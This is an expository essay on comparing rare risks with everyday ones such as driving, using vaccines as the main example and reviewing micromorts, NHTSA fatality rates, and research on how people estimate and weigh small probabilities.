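# Judging rare catastrophic threats against everyday hazards

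## Comparing a vaccine with a commute: the argument and the units

Risk comparison means explaining an unfamiliar danger by setting it beside a familiar one. Doctors, officials and journalists do this for vaccines, flights, power stations and new technologies, often using driving as the familiar danger. Driving suits the purpose because most adults do it, it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and governments publish the count. Research on how people judge such dangers grew out of the 1960s, when experts who thought nuclear power was safe found that much of the public disagreed.

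Vaccines are the standard example. In *Are vaccines safe?*, a question-and-answer page from the US National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, the pediatrician Paul Offit writes that the most dangerous part of getting a vaccine is probably the drive to the doctor's office. In April 2021, after British regulators had linked the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid vaccine to rare blood clots, the government adviser Stephen Reicher told the BBC that having the jab was safer than driving or cycling to work, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In *How to Inform Vaccine Hesitant Individuals about the Potential Risks*, Maity, von Schlegell and Longo (2022) point out that Canada had 6 traffic deaths per 100,000 licensed drivers in 2020, that this does not deter new drivers, and that the risk from Covid vaccination is lower. They suggest that seeing such figures side by side may change hesitant people's minds.

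Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion, and it is convenient to call the whole the argument from driving:

1. This risk is smaller than that of driving.
2. You accept driving.
3. Whoever accepts a risk should accept any smaller one.

So you should accept this risk.

Nobody quoted above states the third premise, and Maity and colleagues might well reject it, since they say that people drive because the benefits outweigh the risk. But the argument needs something like it, because the first two premises report only facts, one about the size of two risks and one about what a person does, and no "should" follows from those facts alone. With the third premise, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

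Premise 1 holds if the two figures measure the same harm over comparable exposures, and if the evidence for both is good enough to rank them. Premise 2 holds if the person knows roughly how dangerous driving is and accepts the danger willingly, rather than driving because they need to reach a job thirty miles away. Premise 3 holds if size is the only feature of a risk that matters in deciding whether to take it, so that benefits, alternatives, and traits such as dread or novelty make no difference.

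### What a risk is

The word "smaller" in Premise 1 treats a risk as a quantity, like a weight. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition on which that is not quite right. They were consultants who worked on nuclear safety, and they began from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers make up a list, each line of which has a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

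*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Full Fact's *The chance of being killed by a cow* (2021), a check of the comparisons then in circulation, gives figures for part of a list of possible outcomes from the AstraZeneca vaccine in spring 2021. The British medicines regulator had 79 reported cases of the rare clots, 19 of them fatal, and put the chance of one at about four in a million after a dose. So the list has a sore arm, which is common and trivial; a clot that the patient survives, at about three in a million; and a fatal clot, at about one in a million. Kaplan and Garrick would add a last line for outcomes nobody has thought of yet, with its own probability.

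People often reduce such a list to one number, the expected loss, by multiplying each consequence by its probability and adding up the products. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, not probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as one certain death, but hardly anyone would call those the same risk. Their alternative is a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. The curves for two courses of action may cross, in which case neither risk is simply the bigger one.

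Premise 1 avoids this problem by using only one consequence, almost always death. The loss of detail is perhaps tolerable when comparing a dose of vaccine with a drive to work, where few lives are at stake at any one time. It is much less tolerable when one of the hazards is a reactor accident.

### Exposure, baseline and added risk

Even a single consequence has no definite probability until one specifies the exposure, which is the unit over which the risk is counted, such as a dose, a mile, a trip, a year, or a lifetime. Engineers usually count risk per year, as in TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. Anesthetists quote the risk of death from a general anesthetic per operation, at about 1 in 100,000 according to the mathematics magazine *Plus*.

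The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Full Fact found that about one person in 35,720 in Britain dies in a road accident each year, or 28 in a million, and so judged correct the claim that people were far more likely to die in a car crash that year than from the vaccine. But the vaccine figure of one in a million is for a single dose, while the road figure covers a whole year. Spread evenly over the year, the British road risk is about 0.08 in a million per day, which makes the dose about thirteen times more dangerous than a day on the roads. Both calculations are correct, though neither allows for the Covid deaths that the dose prevents. Offit's remark has a similar mismatch, because he speaks of one drive to the doctor but supports the point with the 30,000 or so people who die in American car accidents in a year.

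The baseline risk is the chance of the harm without the exposure, and the added risk is the increase the exposure causes. Clots in the veins of the brain also occur in people who have had no vaccine, so a simple count of clots after vaccination would include some that would have happened anyway. NIHR Bristol BRC's *New study of 46 million adults in England* therefore reports the excess, which was one to three extra people per million with such a clot after the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. "This doubles your risk" is similarly uninformative without the baseline, because doubling a risk of one in a million adds only one in a million, while doubling a risk of one in a hundred adds one in a hundred.

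### The micromort and the commute

Figures such as 1 in 35,720 are awkward to compare. In *Life and Death Decisions*, the Stanford decision analyst Ronald Howard (1983) proposed the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. In this unit, the risk of a fatal clot was about 1 micromort per dose, the risk from the anesthetic is 10 per operation, and the Canadian traffic risk that Maity and colleagues use is 60 per licensed driver per year.

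Howard used the micromort chiefly to weigh small risks against money and other benefits. He imagined offering a person money to swallow a pill that kills with probability *p*, and asked how much the person would want. For a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year, the model gave $2.43 per micromort. The price stays about constant up to roughly 1,000 micromorts and then climbs, and at a chance of death a little above one in ten, no sum would be enough. The micromort is therefore a unit for small risks. Howard also made the comparison with driving. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989), an article for doctors, he put medical risks in perspective by noting that people face about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles.

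That figure matches the one in his earlier table of accident deaths for 1966, and it is badly out of date. The latest full-year count, in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, is 36,640 deaths. In a country of about 340 million people, that is a little under 110 micromorts per person.

For a commute the more useful figure is the rate per mile. NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles that vehicles traveled in 2025. Take someone who drives 30 miles a day, there and back, on 230 days a year. That is 6,900 miles, and

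6,900 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.000076

or 76 micromorts a year. Divided by 230, it is 0.33 micromorts for each working day, so that one micromort corresponds to about three days of commuting, or 91 miles. The 2024 rate of 1.19 would have given 82 a year and 0.36 a day. There is a newer figure of 0.99 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), but it covers only the first quarter of 2026, and first quarters tend to run below the year as a whole.

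The same rate gives very different numbers for different exposures:

| Exposure | Micromorts at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|
| A 10-mile round trip to a doctor | 0.11 |
| One day's 30-mile commute | 0.33 |
| A year of commuting, 230 days | 76 |
| Forty years of the same commute | about 3,000 |

The last row shows roughly a 1 in 330 chance of death, and the first shows about 1 in 9 million. For Offit's sentence to be literally true, a vaccine's risk must be lower than the figure in the first row.

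These numbers are only a rough guide to a driver's own risk. NHTSA counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road, including passengers, pedestrians and others outside the vehicle, and divides by the miles that vehicles travel, so some of the 76 micromorts belong to people other than the driver. The risk also depends on the state and the driver. The same commute comes to 32 micromorts a year at Rhode Island's 2025 rate, the lowest of any state, and 110 at New Mexico's, the highest. When Howard presented his paper, an audience member objected that about 90 percent of fatal falls happen to people aged 65 and over, so a 20-year-old should not use the average for falls. Howard agreed that people should adjust the general figure to their own case, but warned that everybody thinks he is a better driver than everybody else.

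### Frequency, degree of belief and Knight's uncertainty

Howard's advice shows that "probability" can mean two things. The figure of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is a frequency, which the agency got by counting. Nobody can count how often one particular commuter dies tomorrow, because tomorrow happens only once, so saying that his chance is 0.33 in a million expresses a degree of belief. That number is calculated from the frequency on the assumption that he is much like the other people in the count.

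Kaplan and Garrick thought that most of the long dispute over what probability means came from using one word for these two ideas, and they kept "probability" for the degree of belief. They used a lottery to give such beliefs a scale. Suppose a basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower, and one can use the same figure for a horse race or any other event that happens only once. On this scale, a micromort is the confidence one has of drawing the single marked coupon from a basket of a million.

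Degrees of belief depend on evidence. Kaplan and Garrick mention that somebody put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. Before he knew about it, the man would have said that reaching in for his mail was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Some beliefs are still better founded than others. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability, which is a stronger claim than many who share their view of probability would accept.

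Frequencies and degrees of belief can also be used together. There may be a true frequency of fatal clots per million doses, and while a vaccine is new, people can only have beliefs about what it is. Aven (2010) says that when a situation can recur, the probabilities in the list are unknown frequencies, and degrees of belief express the uncertainty about them. There is little uncertainty about the overall rate for American driving, because billions of miles are recorded every day. For a new product, the plausible rates may range from near zero to alarmingly high, even if the best single estimate is the same as for driving.

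The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He called it risk when the chances can be worked out, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. He called it uncertainty when there is no sound basis for a number, typically because the situation is too unlike any before it. Kaplan and Garrick use the terms differently. For them, an heir who does not know whether he will get one million dollars or two faces uncertainty but no risk, because he stands to lose nothing.

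Knight disagrees with Kaplan and Garrick about substance as well as terms. Knight held that some chances cannot be measured, whereas Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data are scarce, probability is the only thing to use. The disagreement barely affects a comparison between driving and a vaccine that hundreds of millions of people have had, since there are records for both. But it is central to Premise 1 when a technology has no record. On Kaplan and Garrick's view, "smaller than driving" then compares someone's degree of belief with a counted frequency, while on Knight's there may be no number to compare with that frequency.

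## How well people estimate and weigh small chances

Judging whether a vaccine is safer than driving, and acting on the answer, requires both estimating and weighing. Estimating means forming a roughly correct idea of how often each danger kills. Weighing means letting that frequency affect a choice as much as it should. A person can do one well and the other badly. Someone may know that a fatal clot follows about one dose in a million and still refuse the dose as if the chance were one in a thousand. Someone else may treat every chance in proportion to its size but have the sizes wrong. Bad estimates can lead someone to reject Premise 1 of the argument from driving when it is true, or to accept driving without knowing how dangerous it is, which undermines Premise 2. If people give the dangers of driving too little weight, the fact that they drive is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking.

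### Guesses about 41 causes of death

The standard evidence on how well people estimate small chances comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a series of experiments covering 41 causes of death for which yearly American statistics existed. These ranged from smallpox, which killed nobody, to all diseases together, which killed about 1.74 million people a year. In the experiment most relevant here, 74 people recruited through a campus newspaper advertisement estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

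A few wild guesses can dominate an ordinary average, so the researchers used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses. Some of the results were:

| Cause | Deaths a year | Guess, group given the driving figure | Guess, group given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Smallpox vaccination | 8 | 38 | 14 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
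| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | (50,000 given) | 33,884 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The guesses are too high for most of the rare causes and too low for the common ones, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. The true number of deaths rises 369,000-fold from botulism to heart disease, but the guesses rise only 68-fold in one group and 244-fold in the other.

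The group given the driving figure tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. In the other group the change came at around 250 deaths, though less clearly. The group given the driving figure also made higher guesses for 34 of the 41 causes. This is probably due to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Quoting the road toll before asking an audience to think about a vaccine may therefore raise their guesses about the vaccine.

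Subjects also showed a secondary bias, giving very different guesses for causes with similar death tolls. Tornadoes killed slightly fewer people than lightning, yet subjects put the tornado toll five to seven times higher. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the group asked to guess both put the ratio at 33. The researchers separated this bias from the flattening by fitting a curve to each group's guesses and measuring how far each cause lay from it. Floods, tornadoes, motor accidents and cancer lay above the curve, while asthma, diabetes, stroke and tuberculosis lay below. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the overestimated causes as sensational and most of the underestimated ones as "undramatic, quiet killers".

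Smallpox vaccination shows why the two biases need separating. It killed about 8 Americans a year, and the groups guessed 38 and 14, so both overestimated it. But the curves predict guesses of about 225 and 65 for a cause that rare. Both groups guessed roughly a fifth of that, so they underestimated vaccination relative to their usual guesses for such rare causes. The researchers suspected that subjects, when asked how many deaths vaccination causes, thought instead about how likely a vaccinated person is to die. When another 31 students rated that likelihood on a scale from 0 to 20, smallpox vaccination came last of the 41 causes, at 0.71. The explanation remains a conjecture, because across all the causes such ratings did not predict which ones lay above or below the curve. If it is right, the mistake would not harm a patient, who needs to know the chance of death per dose more than the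 national total.

The group that guessed both figures put the toll of driving at about 2,400 times that of smallpox vaccination, when the true ratio was about 6,900. They badly underestimated the ratio but got the order right, which is all Premise 1 needs. People are less reliable when two dangers are closer together. In an earlier experiment in the series, students picked the deadlier of two causes in 71 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50, and they could not be relied on to choose correctly when the tolls differed by less than a factor of two. These were also yearly totals, and nobody asked the subjects to convert them into risks per dose or per trip.

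### News coverage and availability

Lichtenstein and colleagues traced much of the error to availability, the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed the idea a few years earlier. Availability could explain the secondary bias, because a tornado is more memorable than a death from diabetes. It might also explain the flattening, if people recall about as few cases of a common cause as of a rare one.

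Because the news seemed an obvious source of memorable cases, the researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper, the *Eugene Register-Guard*. They found no reported deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23 percent less common than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. Of the researchers' eight measures of experience and drama, the number of reported deaths was the best single predictor of how far a guess lay above or below the curve.

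Explaining the biases to people did not improve their estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students how publicity and vividness distort such judgments and asked them to resist these effects, but they did no better than students who had heard no explanation. In a second attempt, students saw earlier subjects' wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Their changes moved the answers closer to the truth 53.8 percent of the time with the explanation and 52.4 percent without it. The researchers thought it might work better to break a question into parts, such as the population, the number of car trips per person and the chance of death per trip. They also suspected that the biases would be at least as strong for hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal, but they had no way to test this.

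Textbooks have since repeated that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the news is full of them. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) noticed that the original researchers had never tested this claim statistically and that later writers relied almost entirely on their data. He searched 816 articles for replications and found two more datasets with both guesses and a measure of media coverage, one from Germany with 45 people and one from Switzerland with 85. He sorted the causes of death into 22 dramatic and 17 nondramatic ones, leaving two unsorted, and had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was. Then he compared each cause's rank by deaths with its rank in the media and its rank in people's guesses.

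In all three datasets, the media ranked dramatic causes too high and quiet ones too low, but people's guesses showed that pattern only in the original data, from Oregon. Pachur expressed the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if drama matters than if it does not. For the guesses, the factor was 8.2 in the Oregon data and 0.22 in both the German and the Swiss data. For the three datasets together it was 0.14, so the data were about seven times more probable if drama does not matter.

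This is good evidence against a large effect, but it has weaknesses. Ranks don't show how large people's errors are. Someone who believes that tornadoes kill 688 people a year, when they kill 90, may still rank them almost correctly. Pachur acknowledges this and calls the method conservative. His sorting of the causes also relied partly on remarks in the original study about which ones its subjects had overestimated, which makes the effect easier to find in the original data. The Americans' ratings don't have that problem, and with them the original result was only slightly weaker, at 6.2. When Pachur added eight datasets that had guesses but no media measure, the overall Bayes factors rose to 0.40 and 0.67, which still favor no effect, but only weakly. The estimated effect of rated drama was then small but above zero.

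The news itself is clearly skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Among 15 causes, heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of deaths but 7 percent of coverage, while homicide and terrorism together made up more than half of the coverage. The contrast is partly due to the choice of causes, which were the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, terrorism and drug overdoses, added because the media give them so much attention. The article also cites a survey in which a third of people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with a tenth of those who rarely did. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people can be concerned about crime without overestimating how common it is.

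### Deaths in one's own circle

People's guesses follow the true figures to some extent, so if they don't take their estimates from the news, they must get them somewhere else. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, who collected the German data, proposed in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005) that people count the deaths they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. This is still a form of availability, but the search is much narrower. Within such a circle, a heart attack is as memorable as a plane crash, so editors' preference for unusual deaths doesn't distort people's estimates.

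The researchers tested this idea, that people judge a danger by recalling deaths in their own circle, against three others. The first is that people judge a danger by how often they have met the word for it, which the researchers measured partly by counting mentions in print. The second is that people know only the typical toll of a broad category, such as diseases or natural hazards. The third is that people keep a roughly accurate running tally of events without trying to. Recall and the running tally predicted the answers about equally well, and the other two did worse. Most people chose the wrong danger in 199 of 736 comparisons, and recall predicted 162 of these mistakes, which an accurate tally cannot do. But recall also wrongly predicted that most people would make a mistake in 74 comparisons where most were right.

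The Swiss results support the same conclusion. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) found that average guesses of death tolls correlated at 0.87 with the number of deaths people recalled from their own circle, and at 0.38 with the number they recalled from news, films and novels. Among the exceptions were asthma and homicide. The median guess was 50 deaths for each, although asthma killed more than twice as many people in Switzerland. Subjects recalled many homicides from the media but no deaths from asthma.

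A circle of acquaintances is a small sample, though. In the Swiss study, people recalled more deaths from one danger than the other in only 29 percent of the pairs, because they usually knew equally many victims of each, often none. Suppose someone has 200 acquaintances and remembers the past 20 years. At the current American road toll of about 110 micromorts a year, the chance that at least one of them has died in traffic is roughly 36 percent. If all 200 have had one dose of a vaccine that kills one person in a million, the chance that any has died of it is 0.02 percent. This person will probably rank the two dangers correctly, but will recall no deaths from either this vaccine or one that kills one person in 100,000. Recall therefore cannot help them tell a very safe product from a moderately safe one.

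For just over a third of the Swiss subjects, the best-fitting rule was to compare the deaths they could recall and, if that did not decide the matter, choose the danger they dreaded more. For almost as many, it was a rule that adds recalled deaths and dread together. Dread may therefore affect even a judgment about numbers, as well as having a larger effect on how risky a hazard feels.

### Regression to the mean

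The flattening may not have a psychological cause. Hertwig and colleagues argue that much of it is regression to the mean, which appears whenever two measurements agree imperfectly. For example, students who do worst on one exam do less badly, on average, on another, whether it came before or after, even if neither exam is biased.

If true death tolls and guesses both go on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations from their averages, and *r* is the correlation between them, the best predictions are

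predicted guess = *r* × true toll

predicted true toll = *r* × guess

The median subject in the Oregon group with the driving figure had a correlation of 0.66 between guessed and true death tolls. If a cause's true toll is two standard deviations below average, such a person's guess will be about 1.3 below, which looks like overestimating a rare danger. But if the person's guess is two standard deviations below average, the true toll will be only about 1.3 below, which looks like underestimating the danger. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in their German data. People seemed to overestimate rare dangers when the researchers predicted guesses from true tolls, but to underestimate them when the researchers predicted true tolls from guesses.

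People exaggerate the risk of dangers that statisticians know to be rare. But when someone picks out a danger because it seems negligible to them, the better prediction may be that they are underestimating it.

Random error probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Hertwig and colleagues note that if it did, the two lines on their graph would have been mirror images, and they were not quite. The Oregon averages are even harder to explain this way, because averaging over dozens of people removes most of the random error. The averaged guesses correlated with the true tolls at about 0.9, so regression should have pulled them toward the mean by only a tenth. The fitted curve is far flatter than that. For the group given the driving figure, it rises only about 500-fold as the true toll rises a million-fold.

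Lichtenstein and colleagues had already argued against one explanation, that people avoid writing very large numbers, because subjects gave large ratios without difficulty when comparing how often English words occur. Another is that each person, knowing little about most of the causes, moves every guess toward a middling value. Averaging the guesses would not remove this shift. Staying near the middle is reasonable for someone with poor information, because it makes their errors smaller on average. If this explanation is right, a person who guesses that a vaccine kills 38 people when it kills 8 only lacks information, and the remedy is to give them the figure.

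### The weight of a known chance

Even when people know the probability of an outcome, they may not weigh it in proportion to its size. The best-known account of this is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. The theory replaces the probability *p* of an outcome with a decision weight *w*(*p*), which measures how much the outcome counts in the choice. The weight is not a belief about the probability, since someone can know that a chance is 1 in 1,000 and still choose as if it were larger.

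Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the weight. For losses it is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ ÷ (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ measures how far people depart from strict proportion. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. To estimate it, they had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is only $4. The median value of δ for losses was 0.69.

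For a chance of 1 in 1,000, the top of the fraction is 0.001^0.69, or about 0.00851. Adding 0.999^0.69, which is about 0.99931, gives 1.00782, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.0114. So

*w*(0.001) ≈ 0.00851 ÷ 1.0114 ≈ 0.0084

and the outcome counts about 8.4 times as much as its probability warrants. For one micromort the formula gives about 72 in a million.

Those last two results are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman said the formula fits well between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and their students saw no chance smaller than 1 in 100. They added that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them. The losses were also imaginary, since each student received a flat $25.

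For very small chances, the function gives a weight close to *p*^0.69, which shrinks the relative differences between them. A year on British roads, at 28 micromorts, is 28 times as dangerous as a vaccine dose at one micromort, but would count only about 10 times as much. Yet the weight always rises with the probability, so someone who applies this function to both risks, and cares only about the chance of death, will never accept the larger and refuse the smaller. Explaining why someone drives but refuses the vaccine therefore requires another difference between the cases, perhaps in their benefits or in how the person learned about each risk.

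### Described and experienced risks

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) begins with a disagreement between parents and doctors. Parents who looked up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis on an official website read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors had the same statistics, but they had also vaccinated many children and seen almost nothing go wrong.

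Researchers gave six choices between gambles to 100 students in Haifa. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons. In all six problems, the difference was in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them, although in one problem it was small enough to be chance.

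Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an event has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of not seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1-in-1,000 event and 100 trials, this is 0.999^100, or about 0.90, so about nine people in ten will not see the event. A doctor who has given 2,000 doses of a vaccine that causes seizures once in 14,000 doses has an 87 percent chance of never having seen a case. The students in Haifa pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per problem, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest.

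Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this might be the entire explanation. A student who has never seen the loss of 32 points does not know it exists, so they are not giving it too little weight. Some of the original results support this objection. Among the students who saw that loss at least as often as expected, 46 percent took the gamble, much closer to the 36 percent in the group with the description, though there were only 13 such students. However, the later half of a student's button presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, and the earlier half only 59 percent. People who rely on what they saw most recently will tend to neglect rare events even after a large sample, because a rare event is unlikely to be recent. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error.

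This disagreement hardly matters to the argument from driving, because on either account people learn about the two risks differently. Most people learn about a vaccine's dangers from a leaflet or a news report, and about the dangers of driving largely by driving. On the figures for the 30-mile commute, 329 out of 330 people will drive to work for forty years without a fatal crash, and all living drivers have avoided one so far. Whatever such a record can prove statistically, it probably makes driving feel safer than it is. If so, a person who drives but refuses the vaccine may be inconsistent, but the argument does not show whether they should give less weight to the vaccine's risk or more to the risk of driving.

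### Probability neglect

The discussion so far assumes that people respond to the size of a chance, though not in proportion. But sometimes an outcome is so frightening or attractive that people think only about it and hardly respond to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect.

Most of the experiments behind the idea come from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). In one, students made a hypothetical choice between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 70 percent chose the money, but when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, 65 percent chose the kiss. In another experiment, students said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1 percent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 percent chance. For a $20 penalty, the medians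 were $1 and $18. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that with emotional outcomes the weighting function rises more steeply just above zero and is flatter in the middle, so people react strongly to the possibility of such an outcome but are not very sensitive to its probability.

Sunstein asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some and 1 in a million for others, and some of them read a gruesome description of the cancer. The students offered less than ten times as much to remove the larger risk, and the difference in risk affected the offers less among those who had read the description.

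The kiss result did not replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalog of replications, reports that Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated the experiment in 2018 and found people slightly less inclined to choose the emotional prize when it was uncertain, the opposite of the original finding. The difference was tiny, at −0.08 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.13 to −0.03.

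That replication involved an attractive prize, but probability neglect matters for risk mainly when the outcome is unpleasant, and there the evidence is somewhat better. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment in which people gambled with bad smells that they really had to endure. The researchers matched each smell to the sum of money that the participant would pay to avoid it, so that the two losses were equally unwelcome. Comparing a shock with a $20 penalty lacks this control. Participants were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money, so it is reasonable to believe that unpleasant feelings dull people's response to probability. However, a bad smell is much less serious than a fatal blood clot, and the participants' reduced sensitivity to probability does not show that they ignored it.

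Some people instead ignore the danger itself. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey published experiments in which people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1 in 100, the bids split into two clusters, one at zero and the other far above the expected loss. This split fits Tversky and Kahneman's warning about very small probabilities, and it makes any average weight hard to interpret. If half of a group gave a 1-in-1,000 chance no weight and the other half gave it a weight of 0.0168, the average would be the 0.0084 worked out above, even though nobody in the group had given it that weight.

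## Why risks of equal size are judged differently

Two risks can have the same known death toll and provoke very different reactions, so mistakes about numbers cannot be the only reason people accept one danger and refuse another. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that much depends on whether people choose the risk. He searched accident records for a rule for how safe a new technology had to be. If Americans had put up with a level of danger for years, he reasoned, they must have found it acceptable given the benefits. This approach is called revealed preference.

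Starr plotted the risk of death in several activities against their estimated benefits in dollars. Voluntary activities seemed to follow one curve and involuntary ones another, far below it. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

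In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results from his. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant. The involuntary curve also had only three usable points, because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural hazards. One of the three was electric power, whose benefit he valued at about $1,000 per person a year, although another defensible method gives about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control seem to matter, but they thought any numerical ratio drawn from these data was speculative.

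Another of the three points was motor vehicles, so Starr counted driving as an involuntary risk. But Premise 2 of the argument from driving holds only if people accept that risk willingly. Both descriptions have some merit. Sunstein has argued that voluntariness is a matter of degree, which depends on how much people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. By that test, driving is fairly voluntary for someone who could take the train and hardly voluntary for someone who lives far from any bus stop. Otway and Cohen also pointed out that accident records reflect the actual level of risk, whereas people base their decisions on the level they perceive.

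### From ratings to two dimensions

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues thought it better to ask people directly. In 1978 they published the results of a long questionnaire completed by 76 people in Oregon, who were members of a civic organization called the League of Women Voters and their husbands. The approach became known as the psychometric method, after the branch of psychology that measures attitudes and abilities.

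The questionnaire covered 30 activities and technologies, from food coloring to nuclear power. Some subjects judged how much risk of death each one posed to society, and others judged its benefits. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Everyone then said whether the present level of each risk was acceptable and, if it was not, how many times safer or riskier the activity could be. They also rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits, including how voluntary the risk was, how soon death would follow, how well scientists understood it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

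Averaging these ratings over the subjects gives a table of 30 hazards by nine traits. Much of the table is repetitive, since hazards that people call new also tend to be called poorly understood. Factor analysis reduces the repetition. It first rescales each trait to have a variance of 1 across the 30 hazards, so the total variance is 9. It then finds the weighted combination of traits that accounts for as much of this total as possible, and a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible. These combinations are the factors, and a trait's loading is its correlation with a factor. The sum of a factor's nine squared loadings is the variance it accounts for.

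Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The first factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance and the second for 37 percent, compared with 59 and 21 percent in 1978.

The first factor is unknown risk. In 2013 its highest loading, 0.98, was for poor understanding among the people exposed, followed by newness, poor scientific knowledge and delayed harm. The second is dread risk, where dread itself loaded at 0.90, followed closely by lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once. Slovic made the two factors famous with a 1987 article in *Science*, which drew on later studies of more hazards and traits. He reported that dread risk mattered most to the public. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted governments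 to regulate it.

The factors show which ratings rise and fall together, but not why. People may think nuclear power is risky because they dread it, or the reverse. The method also cannot isolate the effect of choice, which interested Starr. In 1978 involuntariness loaded almost entirely on unknown risk (0.89, against 0.03 on the other factor), but in 2013 it was split evenly between the two. The hazards that people rated as involuntary were mostly ones they also rated as new and hard to control, so any of these traits might explain the lower tolerance that Starr thought he saw.

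### Cars and vaccines in the ratings

A table in Slovic's article shows how several groups ranked the 30 hazards by risk. The League members, who were laypeople, ranked motor vehicles second and vaccinations last, while experts in risk assessment ranked motor vehicles first and vaccinations 25th. The League members therefore reached the ranking in Premise 1 without help from a doctor or a journalist, at least for the risk to society as a whole.

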